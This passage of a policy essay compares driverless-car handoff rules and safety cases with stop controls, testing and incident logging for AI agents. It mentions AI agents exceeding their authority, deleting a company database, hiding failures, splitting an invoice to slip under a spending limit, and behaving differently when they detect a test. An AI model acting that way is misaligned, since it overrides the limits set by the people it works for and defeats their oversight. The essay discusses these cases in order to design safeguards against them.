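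Existing rules offer little guidance here. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none of those fully specified when operation may resume. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, is more specific. It counts a run as unsafe if the agent restarts without clearance, or acknowledges the interruption but continues.

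The decision to restart should also reflect the current situation. Suppose the shop's user stops the agent from a phone at 11:30 pm, then wakes at 7 am, sees the old question about addresses and taps an answer. Under the design in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a stop withdraws all open requests, so the late answer has no effect and the agent has to ask again. *Faramesh* (2026), another proposal for controlling agents, includes the fresh check after approval that the purchasing agent needed.

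These precautions matter because agents often make mistakes when they resume a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, changed or withdrew part of the request midway. Even capable models often continued with outdated assumptions. Khan found that one toolkit could repeat completed steps after a pause, so an agent could make the same payment twice.

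An undo can also leave the agent's memory inconsistent with the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that engineers can always roll back an agent's memory, but only some of the agent's effects on the world. The opposite mismatch would occur if somebody restored the new database to its state after batch 10 while the agent still had a record of completing batch 20. The agent would then resume at batch 21 and skip 100,000 customers. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's memory and working environment together, while keeping notes from the failed attempt for the agent to use.

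### A stop control that people can reach

A stop control can fail because nobody uses it or because somebody uses it by mistake. Perez illustrates both with the red button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can injure people too, because the escalator stops abruptly.

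The car regulation guards against accidental deactivation with measures such as a long or double press. An agent with good checkpoints could instead let a single tap tell it to finish the current batch and hold, since a mistaken tap would delay the work by only a few minutes. A separate control for halting everything immediately could require a two-second press and display what the halt would leave unfinished. Approving an action should take more effort than stopping one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a version of this in which the user can deny a request from a notification on a locked phone but cannot approve it there.

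The control must also work without the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing the control outside the agent's reasoning. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to isolating it or shutting it off. Shavit and colleagues would extend the user's stop control to any other agents that the first one has started. They also want the company running the agent, or the data centre, to be able to step in when the user can't or won't.

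Many systems fall short of this. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but didn't, the technical means were mostly what was missing, while for economic and informational harms the gap was mostly legal or institutional. In Khan's tests, some actions took effect even after the software had reported cancelling them. Khan fixed this by making every action pass through a separate gate, which blocked all the failures found in the tests. The gate works only if the agent can't bypass it.

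Even a perfect stop button works only if somebody presses it in time. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a seriously misbehaving model, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), and the company is working towards automatic shutdown. Automatic shutdown would help with harm that builds up over minutes, but a nine-second deletion may be over before any monitor recognises it, so the agent has to ask before it starts.

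## Should the law fix numbers or demand a safety case?

If a law required an agent to ask before it deletes anything and to leave its work in a safe state if nobody answers, somebody would have to check that each product does this. One way is to fix numbers and test against them, as UN Regulation No. 157 does with its ten-second wait. Another is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or an independent expert examines it. In 2026, driving regulators moved a long way from the first method towards the second.

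### Two new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules, approved two texts on automated driving systems. Both have the same technical requirements and cover driverless cars as well as cars that hand control back to a driver. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Countries in the treaty behind GTRs should start bringing all or part of a GTR into national law, or explain in writing why they can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

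Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, a set of company-wide processes for finding and reducing risks. It must also write a safety case, test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and report on its performance after sale. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session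 report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

### Handoffs without a fixed number of seconds

The new rules sort automated features into two kinds. ADSF-1 features depend on a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request. ADSF-2 features don't, though there may be people in the car. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 car must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the new name for the state in which a fallback ends. According to an SAE International proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car of either kind must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when it leaves its operating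 limits.

A user is ready if "suitably engaged". The adopted text's criteria for this are contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides that area into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instruments. The driver must have looked at one or several of these zones, depending on the feature and the situation.

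Regulation No. 157 makes the car wait ten seconds, whereas GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the new rules refer to "the time available for transition" and give no figure. Presumably the manufacturer has to justify the length of that time in its safety case. The remaining numbers seem mainly to concern records and reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a braking threshold of 4 m/s² in connection with fallbacks, and a duty to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

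Some governments already think the text is too loose. For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC submitted a series of changes to the handoff provisions. One of their papers points out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handoff started by the car begins. Others would add these duties:

- The car warns the driver through at least two senses until the handoff ends, and more strongly if the driver isn't responding "within an expected time".
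- Any film the car is showing stops when the handoff starts.
- The car falls back if there is too little time for a handoff, or if the time runs out and the driver still isn't suitably engaged.

Regulation No. 157 already has versions of most of these duties, but the proposals would bring back its stronger warning without the four-second limit. One approval authority might have insisted on all this anyway when it read a manufacturer's safety case, while another might not have. The amendments group is due to first meet on 7 December 2026, and its last drafts are due by January 2029.

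### China adds set tests

China's first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* that a level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. The standard also requires minimum-risk manoeuvres. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a February draft required the driver to respond promptly to a takeover request, and the car to reduce the risk by itself if the driver didn't.

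So far this resembles the UN rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the standard was based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions added (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). But the checks are more prescriptive. Officials review the company's ability to manage safety and audit its safety file, and third parties then run confirmation tests. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative, lists separate national standards for the track, road and simulation tests. A Chinese manufacturer therefore has to write a safety argument and pass tests that somebody else designed.

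Local rules in China fix numbers too. Under measures Shanghai published in November 2026, a company testing driverless cars must send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may look after one car, or up to three with official approval. A fixed ratio is a crude safeguard, as Waymo's staffing figures showed, but an inspector can check it against a staff rota.

### What a number can settle

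Almost anyone can check compliance with a numerical rule. A stopwatch is enough to find out whether a car waited ten seconds, and a rival manufacturer or a court can repeat the measurement. Every company faces the same requirement, and a small company can look it up without paying specialists to write a safety case.

But fixed numbers go out of date. The ten-second wait now applies at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the rule's original top speed. It is also the same in heavy traffic as on an empty road, even though drivers take longer to respond in heavy traffic. A figure can also be used outside its original purpose, as when Boeing took a three-second delay meant for test pilots and used it to predict how airline crews would behave.

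Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to design for the test. A car could pass by waiting ten seconds and strengthening its warning after four, and still leave most drivers with no idea what was wrong.

But regulators have never relied on numbers alone. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses examples from Regulation No. 157 to distinguish two kinds of requirement. Some have a metric and a reference value, so each test is pass or fail. Others are "soft", and the regulation does not specify how to evaluate them. The duty to leave "sufficient time" for a handoff seems to be a soft requirement. A manufacturer meets such a requirement by showing how the car responds in relevant scenarios and arguing, with evidence, that the response is good enough. The new UN rules rely much more on soft requirements.

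### Who reads the safety case?

A safety case can cover situations that no committee foresaw. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop itself, including flash ice, a lost radio connection, misbehaving passengers and a combination of events "beyond imagination".

They also point out that the rules barely cover what happens after the car has stopped. It may have stopped in a dangerous place, and a remote operator may have to decide whether it can rejoin the traffic or drive slowly to a safer spot. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to extend its safety case to that decision. An AI developer could likewise have to explain who would repair a customer database if its agent stopped partway through moving it.

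This method's weakness is that the company being judged writes the argument. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers don't need approval before they sell a car. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority examines the safety case first, so the method's quality depends on how well that authority does its job.

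The authority may have little to measure against. The UK told the October meeting that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Guidance on the fallback tests has also become vaguer. An April 2026 revision removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing it, and now encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios. Another passage, though, encourages them to justify the number of people in their tests and advises against testing only on engineers.

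Consumer Reports made a similar complaint about the "competent and careful" driver, which it considers an insufficient benchmark without objective criteria for measuring a car against it. The benchmark would be even harder to apply to AI agents. A regulator could compare an AI purchasing agent with a careful clerk, but nobody licenses clerks or counts their mistakes per thousand invoices.

### A safety case for the purchasing agent

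Take the agent that may pay invoices of up to £10,000 without approval. The main claim in its safety case might be that it will cause no serious loss if the finance manager doesn't answer a request. Three further claims could support this:

1. Software outside the model blocks every payment above £10,000. The evidence would be a code review and repeated attempts to get round the block.
2. The manager or a deputy normally answers before the bank's cut-off. The evidence would be the company's message logs.
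3. If neither answers, the agent takes the invoice out of the payment run and warns the supplier. The evidence would be tests in which nobody replies.

All three can be true while the main claim is false. An agent trying to finish its task could split an £18,000 invoice into two payments of £9,000, neither of which needs approval. A test of the £10,000 limit wouldn't reveal this, but a reviewer who read the whole argument and looked for ways round it might notice. This is the main advantage of having a person examine a safety case.

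That kind of review is expensive. Few companies make automated cars, but any business can build an agent from a commercial model and a few tools, and no authority could study a long safety case for every agent. Full safety cases are realistic for products that many people use or that can do great damage. For a small shop's own agent, a standard set of tests would probably achieve more.

### What would a handoff test measure?

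Such a test could follow the steps of the handoff. Some results suit a fixed pass mark, but others depend so much on the job that the developer would have to justify a target.

| What the test checks | How to check it | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks when it should | Pairs of tasks that differ only in whether there is a reason to ask | Fixed pass mark where software can detect the trigger, otherwise an argued target |
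| It doesn't ask needlessly | The harmless task in each pair | Argued target that fits the reviewers' workload |
| It asks early enough | Tasks with different deadlines | The lead-time formula |
| It holds back while it waits | A late answer, with other actions running in parallel | Fixed rule that no held action takes effect |
| It falls back properly | No answer at all | Match with a safe state that the developer declared beforehand |
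| People can decide well | Ordinary users review requests, some containing planted errors | Argued target based on user studies |

The paired tasks follow the design of Liu and colleagues' *AgentAbstain*. The tester should inspect the accounts and databases afterwards rather than rely on the agent's report, since agents sometimes hide failures. The last row would be the slowest and most expensive to test because it needs human participants. Most agent benchmarks use a simulated user instead, which can show whether the agent asked but not whether a tired finance manager would have understood the question.

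A tester can use simple statistics to work out how many runs are needed. If an agent asks correctly in all 300 independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 cases of that kind. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one. Nobody could repeat a track test of a car that often, but a computer can run thousands of agent tasks overnight. Current agents would fail much sooner. An agent that exceeded its authority in 19.2% of runs, the rate Zhang, Li and colleagues found, would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 15 runs.

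These figures apply only to situations that resemble the test cases. Testing the agent on three thousand invoices provides very little evidence about whether it would ask before deleting a supplier's account.

### Who should run it?

Developers can test most cheaply, but they also have the most to gain from a pass. An outside assessor could let them run most of the tests, then repeat a sample with tasks the developer has never seen. The draft UN guidance allows something similar for cars. Assessors choose confirmation tests after reading the safety case, and may test a car within, at or beyond its operating limits. Feng and colleagues suggested that government institutes and independent evaluators do this kind of work on agents.

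It is less obvious what the assessor should test, because one company often makes the model, another the toolkit that runs it, and a third the finished product. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have considered a similar division for cars, in which an authority would approve the driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle type. But the requirements are hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

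All three problems would arise with agents. The toolkits that Khan tested let some actions go ahead during a pause, and testing the model alone would not have found that fault. The toolkit maker could supply evidence that a pause stops every action, and the model maker could supply evidence of how often the model detects missing information. Somebody would still have to test the finished product with the tools it will use.

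### When the model changes every month

Approving a product makes most sense if the product then stays the same, but AI agents change after approval, and cars increasingly do too. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that carmakers have an "AI management system" covering their data, model development, testing and change control. A regulator would check these processes without having to approve the car again after each model update. The UN group has postponed deciding which updates need fresh approval until its next phase of work.

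Good processes are necessary for agents too, but a regulator should also want results. Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks did not predict restraint, so a new model may be better at almost everything and still ask a human less often. The developer could repeat the whole handoff test before each release and delay the release if the agent scored below a pass mark. If one run costs 20p, 3,000 runs a month cost £600, which is affordable for a commercial product.

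The developer should compare each version with the one the assessor originally examined. Suppose that at approval the agent asks in 99% of the cases where it should, and each monthly update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. No single update looks alarming, but after a year the rate is 93%, and the agent misses seven times as many cases as before.

Checks that run outside the model need less retesting when the model changes. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software works the same way whichever model is behind it, although a more capable model may be better at getting around it, for example by splitting an invoice.

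### When the agent notices the test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Engineers had to build that software deliberately, but an AI agent could behave differently in a test without anyone intending it, because it can detect clues such as an invented company name, an inbox with only three messages or instructions that mention a simulation.

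In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, instructions that described a simulation probably made the models more reckless. A regulator would have a worse problem with a model that became more careful when it suspected it was being tested, because it would pass the test and then be less careful in real use.

A single good run also proves little, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested, because the one Anthropic model that stopped usually carried on in reruns. Japan has raised a related concern that when a car uses one AI model for the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce what the model did or find out why.

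A developer could make the tests more realistic by building them from real past jobs, with names and amounts changed. But the best check is to compare test results with ordinary use. Suppose an agent asks first in 490 (98%) of 500 test cases that require it to ask. An auditor then examines 500 similar actions from customers' logs and finds that the agent asked before 430 (86%) of them. That gap of 12 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The agent might recognise tests, or customers' jobs might be messier than the test cases. Either way, the test result is not a good guide to how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

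### What to log and what to report

That comparison is possible only if the agent's software keeps good records. For each request, it should store what triggered it, exactly what the user saw, when the user opened it and what they answered. It should also record the model version, any setting that let the agent skip a request, and every fallback and restart. Recording a fixed number of steps before and after an event would be more useful than recording seven seconds on each side, as cars do, because an agent may do nothing for an hour and then take thirty actions in a minute.

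According to Consumer Reports, the UN rules require manufacturers to notify authorities of critical occurrences promptly, report on significant events soon afterwards, and describe broader trends periodically. A similar scheme for AI agents might look like this.

| Event | When the regulator should hear of it |
|---|---|
| The agent took an irreversible action without a required request | Within days |
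| An action took effect after a person had refused it or pressed stop | Within days |
| A fallback ended outside the declared safe state | Within weeks |
| Nobody answered a request in time | In periodic totals |
| The agent sent a request and a person answered it | In periodic totals, with the number of jobs |

The third row fills a gap in the car rules. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the UN text requires no report if a car reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or obstructs other road users while stopping (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under the same wording, a developer would report an agent that failed to stop, but not one that stopped with half the customer records in the wrong database. Kröger and Brettin cite research on judging a fallback by how often it happens, how risky the resulting position is and how readily somebody resolves it. A developer could report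 all three for an agent.

Incident totals are misleading without the number of jobs. An agent with 12 serious incidents in six million jobs has a higher total than one with 3 in 300,000, but a lower rate: two per million compared with ten. Consumer Reports makes the same point about crash counts, and wants US reporting to include the distance that cars travel with the system switched on.

Incident reports also arrive late, so regulators look for earlier signs of danger. The European Commission tested some on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For agents, possible signs include approvals given faster than anyone could read the request and blocked attempts to exceed a spending limit. A regulator should test these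 signs against known incidents before relying on them.

Full logs contain customers' names, prices and private messages, so most should stay with the company that uses the agent, and the regulator should normally receive only totals. In a dispute, however, a court should be able to obtain the full logs. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court authorised courts to require manufacturers and others who control automated-driving data to hand over complete records when needed to find the cause of a crash. A similar power over agents' logs would let a court see exactly what the approval prompt showed before the developer clicked on it.
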